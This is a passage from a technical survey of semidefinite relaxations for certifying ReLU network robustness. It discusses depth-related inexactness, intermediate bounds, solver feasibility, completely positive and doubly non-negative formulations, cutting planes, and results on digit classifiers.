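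These errors can prevent certification. Suppose the wrong class scores z₂ and the right class scores x/2 + 0.6. (Always-active neurons can carry x to the last layer, and the SDP replaces them with their linear formulas.) The true worst-case margin, the wrong class's score minus the right class's, is −0.1. The triangle relaxation gives exactly this value, and so does the SDP if the network has only the first of the two layers. For the two-layer chain, the SDP's bound is positive even with the intermediate bounds, so the SDP fails to certify the network.

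The chain is artificial in that every neuron after the first is always active, so a verifier that substitutes the linear formula for those neurons gets back the one-layer problem. Adding the triangle's upper edge as a constraint also fixes the loose bound on the chain, a remedy that Brown and colleagues credit to Batten and colleagues.

### The ball becomes a hyperboloid

Zhang uses the same chain to explain why depth makes the relaxation inexact for the problem of reaching a target output. The clean input is −k with k > 0, and the task is to find the nearest input whose output lies within ρ of a target ẑ > ρ. The true distance to that input is k + ẑ − ρ for either number of layers.

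Fix the first neuron's output vector 𝐳, and let θ be its angle to 𝐞. The nearest input vector that permits 𝐳 lies at the distance

|𝐳| + k cos θ

from −k𝐞. Tilting 𝐳 away from the axis makes the second term smaller. The relaxation is exact only if every permitted tilt lengthens 𝐳 by at least as much.

With one layer, 𝐳 is the output itself and must lie in the ball of radius ρ around ẑ𝐞. The lowest point of the ball is on the axis, and the surface curves upwards from there, so tilted vectors quickly become longer. With two layers, 𝐳 only has to be a vector that the second neuron can turn into an acceptable output. The condition for that is the one that restricted 𝐱 in the one-layer problem:

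|𝐳 − 2ẑ𝐞| − |𝐳| ≤ 2ρ.

A hyperboloid has replaced the ball. Its surface curves downwards away from the axis, so a tilted vector may be barely longer than the upright one. Zhang concludes that the upright vector is generally the best choice on the ball but not on the hyperboloid.

For this chain, exactness with one layer requires k ≤ ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/ρ, which holds for any sufficiently small ρ. With two layers, it requires k ≤ ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/(ẑ + ρ). The right-hand side is now always less than ẑ, so a small ρ no longer guarantees exactness. With k = 1 and ẑ = 1, the one-layer SDP is exact up to ρ = 0.5, while the two-layer SDP is not exact for any ρ between 0 and 1.

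| ρ | True distance | SDP, one layer | SDP, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.890 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.686 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.232 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 | 0.211 |

Depth also loosens the bound in the usual robustness problem. If the network misclassifies the input once the output reaches τ, the one-layer relaxation is exact for τ ≥ k, and the two-layer relaxation only for τ ≥ 2k. With k = 1 and τ = 0.25, the true distance is 1.25, but the SDP's lower bound is 1 for one layer and 0.5 for two.

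The relaxation remains exact at every depth if the clean input already produces an acceptable output. The distance is then zero, which forces all the input vectors onto the axis. When all the vectors entering a layer lie on the axis, the vectors leaving it do too, so no later layer can introduce an error.

### Experiments with more than one layer

Zhang tested this on the two digit classifiers from the one-layer experiments, using their first layer, their first two layers and so on. The fully connected network has three layers of 50 neurons. The convolutional one has layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Zhang again judged exactness by the ratio of the solution's two largest eigenvalues.

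On the convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in 100% of instances for one layer and in 0% for two or more. On the fully connected network, it was mostly exact for one layer and loose for several.

The bounds could still have been useful despite the 0% result, because the eigenvalue test is pass or fail, and a solution with a small sideways component fails it even if its bound is nearly right. The solver for the convolutional network was also a local search, which stopped after five failed attempts from random starting points. Zhang found that it consistently succeeded when the relaxation was exact, but had no guarantee of this for several layers. The SDP in these experiments also had no intermediate bounds. In the chain, those bounds reduce the error without removing it, so adding them here might have improved the final bounds without making any more solutions pass the test.

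### The disagreement over intermediate bounds

Raghunathan and colleagues found intermediate bounds indispensable for a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the only one of their three networks with more than one hidden layer. They trained it against attacks and tested it with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Their SDP left 18% of test images uncertified with the bounds and more than 90% without them.

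Ueda and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion and call the bounds harmful. They argue that semidefinite verifiers inherited the bounds from linear programming, where the triangle relaxation requires them, and that the quadratic encoding of the ReLU doesn't need them. In their experiments, removing the bounds changed the SDP's optimal value only slightly and let the solver handle much deeper networks.

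The inheritance argument is correct about validity. But the bounds are meant to tighten the relaxation, and only measurements can show how much they tighten it.

The two experiments measured different things on different networks. Ueda and colleagues used ordinarily trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and compared optimal values, not numbers of certified images. Certification depends on the sign of the bound, so a small change in the optimum can eliminate many certificates if the margins are small. Ueda and colleagues also averaged only over instances that every method solved, and one method solved only one of 50 instances at ten layers and none at greater depth. The average therefore almost exclusively describes networks of up to eight layers. In the chain, the bounds lower the relaxed output by 0.05 at two layers and by 0.21 at ten.

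A third study, *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022), directly compares its SDP-based verifier with and without bounds on the hidden neurons. The three networks tested classify digits, have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and differ only in their training. The allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball, and the table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 at the smallest and largest radius tested for each network. The "attack" column counts the images on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit on the number any verifier can certify.

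| Training | Radius | Attack | With bounds | Without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 |
| Against attacks | 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 |
| To make the linear bound small | 1.0 | 755 | 730 | 708 |
| To make the linear bound small | 1.5 | 505 | 391 | 350 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 |

Removing the bounds halves the number of certificates for the ordinarily trained network at the larger radius, but makes little difference for the network trained against attacks. On the ordinarily trained network, the version with bounds took about five times as long per image.

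Training alone can't explain the disagreement, because Raghunathan and colleagues lost nearly all their certificates on a network trained against attacks. The shape of the input set probably contributes. In a box where each of 784 pixels can change by up to 0.1, the sideways components of the input vectors can have a total squared length of 7.84, compared with 1 in a ball of radius 1. In a network without biases, each further layer can multiply the total squared length of the vectors by up to ‖W‖², so three layers with ‖W‖ = 3 could multiply it by 729. Intermediate bounds cap each neuron's square directly, so they should matter most for large input sets, large weights and many layers.

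On this evidence, the bounds are worth keeping whenever the solver can handle them. The results of Ueda and colleagues support dropping them only when the solver fails, because a looser bound is better than none.

### How the solver runs out of room

A standard interior-point solver works with matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive, so it needs the SDP to be strictly feasible, or at least to leave reasonable room around its iterates. Without strict feasibility, the SDP and its dual still have the same optimal value, as shown above, but optimal multipliers may not exist and rounding errors can dominate. Ueda and colleagues found that the SDPs for deep networks lose this room, and named the effect interior-point vanishing.

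One of their two explanations concerns neurons that are inactive on the whole input box. If the computed upper bound on a neuron's output is u = 0, the constraint P[z²] ≤ (l + u)P[z] − lu becomes P[z²] ≤ lP[z]. The right-hand side is at most zero because l ≤ 0 and P[z] ≥ 0. P[z²] is a diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix, so it can't be negative and must equal zero. A single such neuron therefore rules out strict feasibility for the whole network, as a fixed pixel does.

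Ueda and colleagues remove the inactive neurons they can identify, but conclude that removal can't solve the problem because some go undetected. However, a missed neuron has u > 0 in the SDP, so the argument above no longer forces its diagonal entry to be zero. If its pre-activation vector has any sideways component, its output can be a short, almost horizontal vector. So missed neurons can make the available room very small without eliminating it.

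Their other explanation concerns small weights. The smallest eigenvalue of P is at most its smallest diagonal entry, which for a neuron is |𝐳|². The sphere gives |𝐳| ≤ |𝐬|, and 𝐬 is a weighted sum of the previous layer's vectors plus the bias times 𝐞. If T bounds the total squared length of the previous layer's vectors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

smallest eigenvalue of P ≤ (1 + T)(b² + ‖w‖²),

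where w is the neuron's row of weights and b its bias. One neuron with tiny weights and a tiny bias is enough to press the smallest eigenvalue towards zero. This too limits the room without proving that none is left.

To measure the room, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest λ for which some feasible matrix has no eigenvalue below λ. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. There were 50 instances at each depth for each of two data sets. On handwritten digits, the average λ was:

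| Hidden layers | Average λ | Instances the solver finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 · 10⁻⁵ | 98% |
| 4 | 1.7 · 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| 6 | 8.1 · 10⁻⁸ | 98% |
| 8 | 3.5 · 10⁻⁹ | 98% |
| 10 | −4.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 18% |

Since a feasible SDP can't have a negative λ, the last value is a numerical error. Ueda and colleagues read it as evidence that strict feasibility fails at ten layers, but the table fits a steady decline equally well. Up to eight layers, λ shrinks by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two added layers. At that rate it would be near 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, which is smaller than the error. For a solver using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and zero hardly matters.

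Ueda and colleagues also checked four networks from earlier verification studies, with 100 neurons per layer and one instance each. Of the three networks with two hidden layers, two gave positive values of λ, about 10⁻⁴ and 5 · 10⁻⁵. The third gave −1.3 · 10⁻⁵, and a nine-layer network gave −1.8 · 10⁻⁴. They count all four as cases of the problem. But the two positive values are larger than the average for the two-layer networks that their solver handled easily. The negative values show that the ordinary-precision solver used here made errors at least that large.

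### Five attempts to restore it

The main experiment used full-size digit images and networks with 20 neurons per layer and 2 to 16 hidden layers, with five networks per depth and ten images. An instance counted as solved if the primal and dual values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. Ueda and colleagues compared five modifications with two existing methods, the original SDP and LayerSDP. LayerSDP, by Batten and colleagues, splits the original SDP's matrix by layers and adds the triangle's upper edges.

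- *Removing the bounds* deletes the intermediate bounds and keeps the input box.
- *Loosening the equations* lets each lifted ReLU equation be off by up to 0.01.
- *The leaky version* lets a neuron with a negative pre-activation s output any value between 0.01s and 0, and turns the ReLU equation into an inequality.
- *Matrix scaling* rescales each variable by its upper bound.
- *Weight scaling* divides each layer's weights by the length of its shortest row and compensates in the output layer.

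| Hidden layers | Original SDP | LayerSDP | Bounds removed | Equations loosened | Leaky version | Matrix scaling | Weight scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
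| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the matrix can't explain the collapse between eight and twelve layers. Most of the rows belong to the 784 pixels, so going from 2 to 16 layers increases the matrix from 825 rows to at most 1,105, which multiplies the work per iteration by about 2.4.

Removing the bounds was the most effective change. The original SDP failed on 144 of the 350 instances, and the version without bounds solved 127 of these. Loosening the equations was the second most effective, but it weakened the resulting bound noticeably more. Both changes enlarge the feasible set, so the bounds they produce are safe.

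The two scaling methods did worse than the original SDP at eight and ten layers. Rescaling variables can make a small strictly feasible region easier for a solver to use, but it can't create one. The failure of weight scaling is also evidence against small weights as the main cause, since weight scaling removes the short rows that are responsible according to the eigenvalue bound.

The measured room, λ, also does not fully explain the solver's successes. On the small images, removing the intermediate bounds raised the average λ at ten layers to 9 · 10⁻¹⁰, but at twelve layers the average was again slightly negative. Yet on the full-size images, the solver finished every twelve-layer instance without these bounds. The number of constraints, their scaling or the size of the multipliers may matter too.

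Facial reduction is a more systematic remedy for SDPs without strict feasibility. It rewrites the problem with a smaller matrix, which may restore strict feasibility. Ueda and colleagues did not try it because each reduction step requires solving another SDP and can introduce new numerical problems. They suggest a version tailored to neural networks as future work.

The percentages show how often the solver converged, not how often it proved robustness. The growing error in the chain suggests that the bounds for deep networks can be loose, so these networks may need additional constraints to make the bound useful. However, LayerSDP has more constraints than the original SDP and was the first of the two to fail.

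## Constraints that recover lost exactness

Products of non-negative quantities are non-negative on every forward pass, but Shor's relaxation imposes few of these inequalities on the lifted matrix P. Adding the missing ones can tighten the bound.

The smallest example is the earlier problem of maximizing x subject to x² = x and x ≤ 0.7, where the relaxation allows x = X = 0.7. Since x and 0.7 − x are both non-negative, their product is too, which adds the constraint 0.7x − X ≥ 0 to the relaxation. Together with X = x, this leaves only x = 0, the true maximum.

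### A product that the SDP gets wrong

For the network with z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and inputs between −1 and 1, the SDP's bound on z₁ + z₂ is 2.414 and the true maximum is 2. With 𝐞 = (1, 0), the relaxed solution has these vectors for the positive parts z and the negative parts r = z − s:

𝐳₁ ≈ (1.207, 0.5),  𝐳₂ ≈ (1.207, −0.5),
𝐫₁ ≈ (0.207, −0.5),  𝐫₂ ≈ (0.207, 0.5).

Each negative part is 0.207, which is positive. But P[r₁r₂] is 0.043 − 0.25 ≈ −0.207, or exactly −(√2 − 1)/2, and the product of two non-negative numbers cannot be negative.

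This is the SDP's only optimal solution, because every optimal matrix must make all the terms in the earlier certificate zero, and that determines P completely. Requiring P[r₁r₂] ≥ 0 removes this one matrix, and the optimum must fall. An identity shows by how much at least:

7/3 − (z₁ + z₂) =
 (1 − x₁²) + ⅓(1 − x₂²) + r₁r₂
 + ¼(z₁ + z₂ − 2)²
 + (4/3)(x₂ − ¾(z₁ − z₂))²
 − (z₁r₁ + z₂r₂).

The term r₁r₂ is new, and its multiplier is 1. The identity proves a bound of 2.333. The best multipliers give 4/√3 ≈ 2.309, which the relaxation attains at 𝐱₁ ≈ (0.962, 0, 0.272), 𝐱₂ = (0, 1, 0) and 𝐳₁, 𝐳₂ ≈ (1.155, ±0.667, 0).

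Some products do not tighten the bound. For example, the slope inequality of Fazlyab and colleagues, written in positive and negative parts, is z₁r₂ + z₂r₁ ≥ 0. The relaxed solution already satisfies this inequality, since the sum there is 1, so adding it leaves the bound at 2.414.

Constraining one product also fixes the two-neuron chain that showed how depth loosens the bound. There z₂ = max(z₁, 0), so the second neuron's negative part is r₂ = z₂ − z₁. The ReLU equation gives 𝐳₂·𝐫₂ = 0, and substituting 𝐳₂ = 𝐳₁ + 𝐫₂ gives |𝐫₂|² = −𝐳₁·𝐫₂. Requiring P[z₁r₂] ≥ 0 therefore forces 𝐫₂ to be zero, so the second layer passes 𝐳₁ on unchanged, as it does in the real network.

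### An exact convex formulation

Brown and colleagues make the lifted problem exact by replacing P ⪰ 0 with the stronger condition that P be completely positive. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms yyᵀ in which no vector y has a negative entry. Every positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of terms yyᵀ, but the vectors may have entries of either sign.

The formulation needs non-negative variables throughout. Inputs and neurons are split into positive and negative parts, and each inequality on the inputs becomes an equation with a slack variable, such as x + t = u with t ≥ 0. Let y collect all these variables. The constraints are then:

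- for every linear equation aᵀy = b, both aᵀP[y] = b and its square, ⟨aaᵀ, P[yyᵀ]⟩ = b²;
- P[zr] = 0 for the two parts of every neuron, and likewise for every input;
- P[1] = 1, and P is completely positive.

The theorem states that this problem has the same optimal value as the verification problem, and that the values P[y] of any optimal matrix are an average of optimal solutions to the verification problem. It holds for ReLU networks when the input set is bounded and described by linear inequalities and the objective is linear. The proof applies a 2009 theorem by Samuel Burer about quadratic programs in general.

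1. Write P as a sum of terms in which the k-th vector has first entry ξₖ and remaining entries yₖ, all non-negative. Since P[1] = 1, the squares ξₖ² add up to 1.
2. A linear equation and its square give Σ ξₖ(aᵀyₖ) = b and Σ (aᵀyₖ)² = b². This is the case of equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which forces aᵀyₖ = ξₖb for every k. Each yₖ/ξₖ therefore satisfies the equation by itself.
3. The ReLU equation says that the products of the two parts, added over all k, give zero. None of these products is negative, so each one is zero.
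4. Each yₖ/ξₖ is thus a real forward pass. (Terms with ξₖ = 0 vanish because the input set is bounded.) P is the average of the lifted matrices of these passes, with weights ξₖ², and its objective value can't exceed the largest true margin.

Step 2 works for every positive semidefinite matrix, but Step 3 fails for some. In the relaxed solution above, the product 𝐳₁·𝐫₁ is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so two terms that each violate the ReLU equation cancel.

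The problem is convex, its objective is linear, and every constraint except the last is a linear equation. The difficulty of verification lies entirely in that last constraint, complete positivity. Zhang and colleagues point out that even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only these two conditions. They imply complete positivity for matrices with at most four rows, but some larger matrices satisfy both without being completely positive. The relaxation is the first in Pablo Parrilo's hierarchy of semidefinite programs. Later programs in the hierarchy approximate the set of completely positive matrices more and more closely, but the computation they require grows rapidly.

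The slack variables matter as much as the neurons. In the two-neuron example, all the products of neuron parts are non-negative in the solution with value 2.309. But r₂ is also non-negative, and so is 1 − x₂, and their product is about −0.141. Imposing the products of this kind gives a better certificate:

13/6 − (z₁ + z₂) =
 ¾(1 − x₁²) + (1/12)(1 − x₂²)
 + (1 + x₂)r₁ + (1 − x₂)r₂
 + ¾(x₁ + r₁ + r₂ − 4/3)²
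 + ¾(r₁ − r₂ + x₂/3)²
 − (3/2)(z₁r₁ + z₂r₂).

It proves a bound of 2.167, and the best multipliers lower this to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162. That is the exact optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation, because a matrix that satisfies all of the relaxation's constraints attains this value. Here, the relaxation removes about 60% of the original gap of 0.414.

With one hidden layer, the relaxation is also at least as tight as the triangle relaxation with interval bounds. For a neuron with l < 0 < u, the difference u − s is a non-negative combination of input slacks, so its product with z is non-negative, which gives |𝐳|² ≤ uz. Similarly, |𝐫|² ≤ |l|r. Since 𝐳 and 𝐫 are perpendicular, the squared length of 𝐳/u + 𝐫/|l| is at most its height, z/u + r/|l|. A vector's height cannot exceed its length, so z/u + r/|l| ≤ 1, which is the upper edge of the triangle.

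An optimal matrix of rank above one can also reveal the worst-case inputs. Brown and colleagues built a deeper network with two inputs that reaches its minimum of −2 at all four corners of the box. The solver returned −2.0002 and a matrix of rank above one. They factored the matrix numerically into four non-negative terms, each of which gave one of the corners. In the earlier example of maximizing |x|, the worst-case inputs were hidden because the solution averaged them. A non-negative factorization recovers them, but one may not exist when the relaxation is loose.

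### Measuring which constraints matter

Brown and colleagues removed the constraints of the doubly non-negative relaxation one group at a time. They tested 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output, and compared each result with the true minimum from a mixed-integer solver. Removing the linear equations for the input set increased the error least, and some bounds stayed exact. The relative error ranged from 243 to about 51,000 without the requirement that entries be non-negative, and from 63 to about 40,000 without the squares of the network equations.

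Errors of this size are a poor measure of how much each group of constraints adds to a practical verifier. Once negative entries are allowed, the squares of the inputs are unbounded, because in this formulation the quadratic form of the box comes from the product of two slacks. The height (s + |𝐬|)/2 can then grow without bound. Without the squared network equations, a neuron's vector is no longer tied to the vectors of its inputs, so its height can also grow without bound. Both programs have no finite optimum if even one output weight has the right sign, so the finite errors presumably depend on where the solver stopped.

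Compared with published methods, the doubly non-negative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. The methods of Fazlyab and colleagues and of Batten and colleagues were sometimes exact, but the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly non-negative relaxation.

Brown and colleagues list the squared network equations among the constraints that the 2018 SDP lacks. This is true of their rewritten version of the SDP, which has separate rows for r. In the original, r is only shorthand for z − Wx − b, so the equations hold automatically. If the experiment used the rewritten version, it made the 2018 SDP look worse than it is.

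### Solving it with two numbers per variable

For the network with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, the relaxation uses a matrix with about 3,800 rows instead of 1,135, because it includes two parts for every input and neuron and two slacks for every input. Each interior-point iteration takes nearly 40 times as much work, even before counting the more than seven million inequalities on the matrix entries.

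Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) therefore solve it by low-rank factorization, a technique from Burer and Renato Monteiro. They write P = YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, and optimize over Y. In the vector picture, each variable has a height and one sideways component. The number of unknowns falls from about n² to 2n, and P is automatically positive semidefinite. But the problem in Y isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

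Without a certificate, a local optimum of the two-column search cannot serve as a safe bound, because its value never exceeds the true worst-case margin. Vectors in a plane whose inner products are all non-negative fit inside a right angle. Rotating that angle onto the positive axes makes all their coordinates non-negative, so a doubly non-negative matrix of rank two is completely positive. By Brown and colleagues' theorem, such a matrix is an average of real forward passes, so the search approaches the true margin from below, as an attack does. If the value is also proved to be the relaxation's optimum, it is a safe bound and the relaxation is exact.

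Such a proof consists of multipliers for which a certificate matrix S, the counterpart of Q in the dual certificates above, is positive semidefinite. For the ordinary SDP, the conditions at a local optimum usually determine the multipliers, so it is enough to compute S once and check its smallest eigenvalue. Here the conditions don't determine the multipliers. If a neuron's negative part is zero, so are its products with all the other variables, and the constraint on each product holds with equality. Hundreds of constraints then restrict the same two coordinates. Their gradients can't be linearly independent, so many sets of multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions. The set that the solver returns may give an S with a negative eigenvalue even when another set would prove optimality.

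Zhang and colleagues search the whole family. They maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S over all multipliers that

- satisfy SY = 0, the stationarity condition;
- are zero for every inequality that holds strictly;
- have the right signs.

If the maximum is at least zero, Y is globally optimal. If it is negative and a condition such as strict feasibility holds, Y is not optimal for the relaxation. In practice, the search allows small violations of the first two conditions to match the solver's tolerances. The search is a semidefinite program as large as the one the factorization was meant to avoid. Any multipliers with S ⪰ 0 would suffice, so the search could stop once it finds some, but the paper leaves a scalable version to future work.

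On random networks like those Brown and colleagues used, the two-column method matched the true optimum in 95% of cases. Across a range of widths and depths, with 100 networks for each, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The method found and certified the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture, and never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of cases, the value was right but the search ran out of time.

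The hidden layers in the deeper networks had four neurons each, and all the weights were random. Whether the relaxation stays exact on large trained networks is an open question, as Zhang and colleagues say. It can be inexact, as in the two-neuron example, where the solution with value 2.162 has rank three, a two-column search can't get above 2, and no certificate exists for that search to find.

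The timing results are promising but partial, and they exclude the time to compute the certificate. On artificial networks with k hidden layers of k neurons each and a single allowed input, the interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, while the time to solve the factorized problem grew roughly linearly.

### Triangle cuts

Methods that need less computation add only selected inequalities to the original SDP. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros et al., 2021) adds the upper edge of the triangle relaxation as a constraint for every neuron, which removes any points the SDP allows above that edge. The resulting bound is at least as tight as the bound from either relaxation alone.

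The problem that the cuts solve also occurs in trained networks. Batten and colleagues tested a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. At three of the perturbation sizes they tried, the plain SDP certified fewer images than the triangle relaxation and took longer.

One inequality per neuron adds very little computation, and the same paper also made the whole program faster. The resulting method, LayerSDP, replaces P with one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires neighbouring matrices to agree on the layer they share. A theorem about sparse matrices guarantees the same bound as the single matrix, because no linear constraint involves a product between layers further apart. Together with the removal of inactive neurons, this cut the time per image from 3,974 to 160 seconds on the network that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained to resist attacks.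 Requiring agreement only on the values of the shared neurons, and not on their products, halved the remaining time but lowered the share of certified images from 91% to 72%. The doubly non-negative relaxation can't use this decomposition without loss, because it constrains every entry of P.

### Product cuts

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio next multiplied the linear inequalities of neighbouring layers in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022). They used the lower and upper bounds of two neurons, or of a neuron and one of its inputs, to add inequalities such as P[(z − l)(u′ − z′)] ≥ 0. They also multiplied the triangle's upper edge by the outputs of other neurons in the same layer. They proved that their bound is at least as tight as that of Batten and colleagues.

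For 784 inputs and a first hidden layer of 100 neurons, the paper's formula gives 868,872 such product inequalities, plus 49,800 for each further pair of 100-neuron layers. Lan and colleagues therefore use only products between neighbouring layers, and only up to 20% of those. They start with the largest weights, where a product restricts the next neuron most. On a classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, this raised the share of certified images from 60% to 82% with the same intermediate bounds, and the time per image from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds.

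In the two-neuron example, neither kind of cut changes the relaxed value of 2.414, because the solution that attains it already satisfies the triangle's upper edges and all the products that Lan and colleagues propose. It violates the product r₁r₂, which they considered but left out because they thought it followed from P ⪰ 0. It does so only when both factors belong to the same neuron, since the product is then a square. Ma and Sojoudi proved this special case in 2020 and concluded that product cuts only add computation time. They had considered a single pair of constraints and only the diagonal entries, on the grounds that the other entries don't appear in the QCQP.

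### Splitting and secant cuts

Ma and Sojoudi take a different approach to reducing the gap. Let y be the vector of variable values, and let X be the block of P that represents their squares and products. The exact problem requires X = yyᵀ, but the relaxation keeps only X ⪰ yyᵀ. It drops the other half, X ⪯ yyᵀ, which requires φᵀXφ ≤ (φᵀy)² for every vector φ. This condition isn't convex, so a semidefinite program can't include it directly.

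A short interval makes it almost convex. If t lies between ξ and ξ′, the quadratic form of these bounds is

t² ≤ (ξ + ξ′)t − ξξ′.

The right-hand side is the secant through the parabola at the two ends of the piece, and it exceeds t² by at most (ξ′ − ξ)²/4 there. This constraint is also a product of two inequalities, but it holds only on one piece of the range. In every forward pass, t lies in some piece, but we don't know beforehand which one.

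The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the SDP and find the eigenvectors of X − yyᵀ with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the relaxed squares are most inflated.
2. For each direction, bound t from below and above with two more SDPs, and divide the range into equal pieces.
3. Solve a linear program that looks for one linear inequality that holds on every piece and fails at the current solution.
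4. Add the inequalities it finds and return to the first step.

The bound never gets worse from one round to the next. It converges to the true optimum if the numbers of rounds and pieces both go to infinity, a guarantee similar to that of any exhaustive search. Brown and colleagues classify the method as a form of branch and bound.

In the two-neuron example, 𝐱₂ has height 0 and length 1, so splitting x₂ at 0 is a natural choice. On the half with 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the box constraint tightens from P[x₂²] ≤ 1 to P[x₂²] ≤ P[x₂]. The SDP's optimum is about 2.192 on this half and, by symmetry, on the other, so no cut from this split can bring the bound below that. (The algorithm would instead pick the direction x₂ + ½(z₁ − z₂), the only one in which the relaxed squares are inflated.) Even splitting x₂ into infinitely many pieces would leave a bound of about 2.10, because 𝐱₁ can still tilt, so the next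 rounds have to split other directions.

Ma and Sojoudi tested the sequential method on Iris, a small data set for classifying flowers by four measurements. With 5 hidden layers, the plain SDP certified every flower tested. With 10 hidden layers, the plain SDP certified none and the sequential method certified 80%. With 15, the plain SDP again certified none, while the sequential method certified 60% with five division points and 100% with twenty. Each flower took 143 to 166 seconds on the 10-layer network, with more than half of that time spent on the linear programs. Lan and colleagues doubt that the method can scale, since every round solves the full SDP again.

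Two later methods also aim to recover the exactness lost in the relaxation. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add a nonlinear constraint and approximate it with a sequence of convex layer-based SDPs. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio derive linear constraints from eigenvectors and combine them with branch and bound, which can close the relaxation gap completely.

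### Order and cost

As upper bounds on the worst-case margin, the relaxations form two chains:

true margin = completely positive ≤ doubly non-negative ≤ Shor's SDP without intermediate bounds,

true margin ≤ product cuts ≤ triangle cuts ≤ the smaller of Shor's SDP and the triangle relaxation.

Brown and colleagues showed that if every intermediate bound and triangle edge gets its own slack variable, the doubly non-negative relaxation implies all products of these inequalities. It is then at least as tight as the relaxation with product cuts. Without those slack variables, nobody has proved for deep networks that either relaxation is always at least as tight as the other.

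| Addition to Shor's SDP | Cost | Bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle cuts | one inequality per neuron | 2.414 |
| Product cuts | up to hundreds of thousands of inequalities | 2.414 |
| Only r₁r₂ ≥ 0 | one inequality | 2.309 |
| One split of x₂ | two SDPs, and up to twice as many for each further split | 2.192 |
| Doubly non-negative | over three times as many rows, and one inequality per entry | 2.162 |
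| Completely positive | no polynomial-time method unless P = NP | 2 |

In this example, the single inequality r₁r₂ ≥ 0 achieves two fifths of what the full doubly non-negative relaxation does. This suggests a middle course of solving the SDP, looking for negative entries among the products of parts and slacks, and adding only the inequalities that the solution violates.

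## What the method has certified on trained networks

Researchers evaluate the SDP on trained image classifiers by counting the test images it certifies, because the relaxation gap of such a network can't be worked out by hand. They compare this count with the counts for methods that need less computation and with the number of images on which an attack fails. No sound verifier can certify more images than that last number.

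### Three digit classifiers in 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their SDP on three classifiers of handwritten digits, none of them trained specifically for this SDP. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with a penalty on the bound from the earlier gradient SDP, and the other with a penalty on the bound from the triangle relaxation. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and learned from adversarial examples that an attack generated during training.

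The comparison used the same 1,000 random test images for every method and allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The table gives the share of images that each method left uncertified. The attack column gives the share that the network got wrong under attack.

| Training | Attack | SDP | Triangle relaxation | Gradient SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| To make the linear bound small | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
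| Against attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

Only the SDP gives useful results on all three networks. It does slightly better than the linear bound even on the network trained to make that bound small.

All the triangle relaxation's error comes from neurons that can switch between active and inactive under the allowed perturbations. Training with a penalty on the linear bound reduces this error directly, and it left few such neurons. The network trained with the gradient penalty has several hundred on a typical input, and their small errors add up to more than the true margin. The gradient SDP uses the same gradient bound for every image, so a network that is steep only far from real images still gets a poor bound.

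The linear program's 100% on the third network is partly due to crude intermediate bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues computed these bounds with interval arithmetic for both relaxations to keep the comparison fair. Dathathri and colleagues later certified 26.6% of test images on the same network with their own linear program.

The SDP left 18% of images uncertified on the third network, but the attack succeeded on only 9%. After the attack, the right class led by an average of 4.5 on images the SDP had certified and only 1.2 on the others. Raghunathan and colleagues suspected that a stronger attack might succeed on many of these close cases. Later results suggest that most of them were robust. Using tighter intermediate bounds, Dathathri and colleagues certified 91.0% of images on the same network, and their attack failed on 93.4%.

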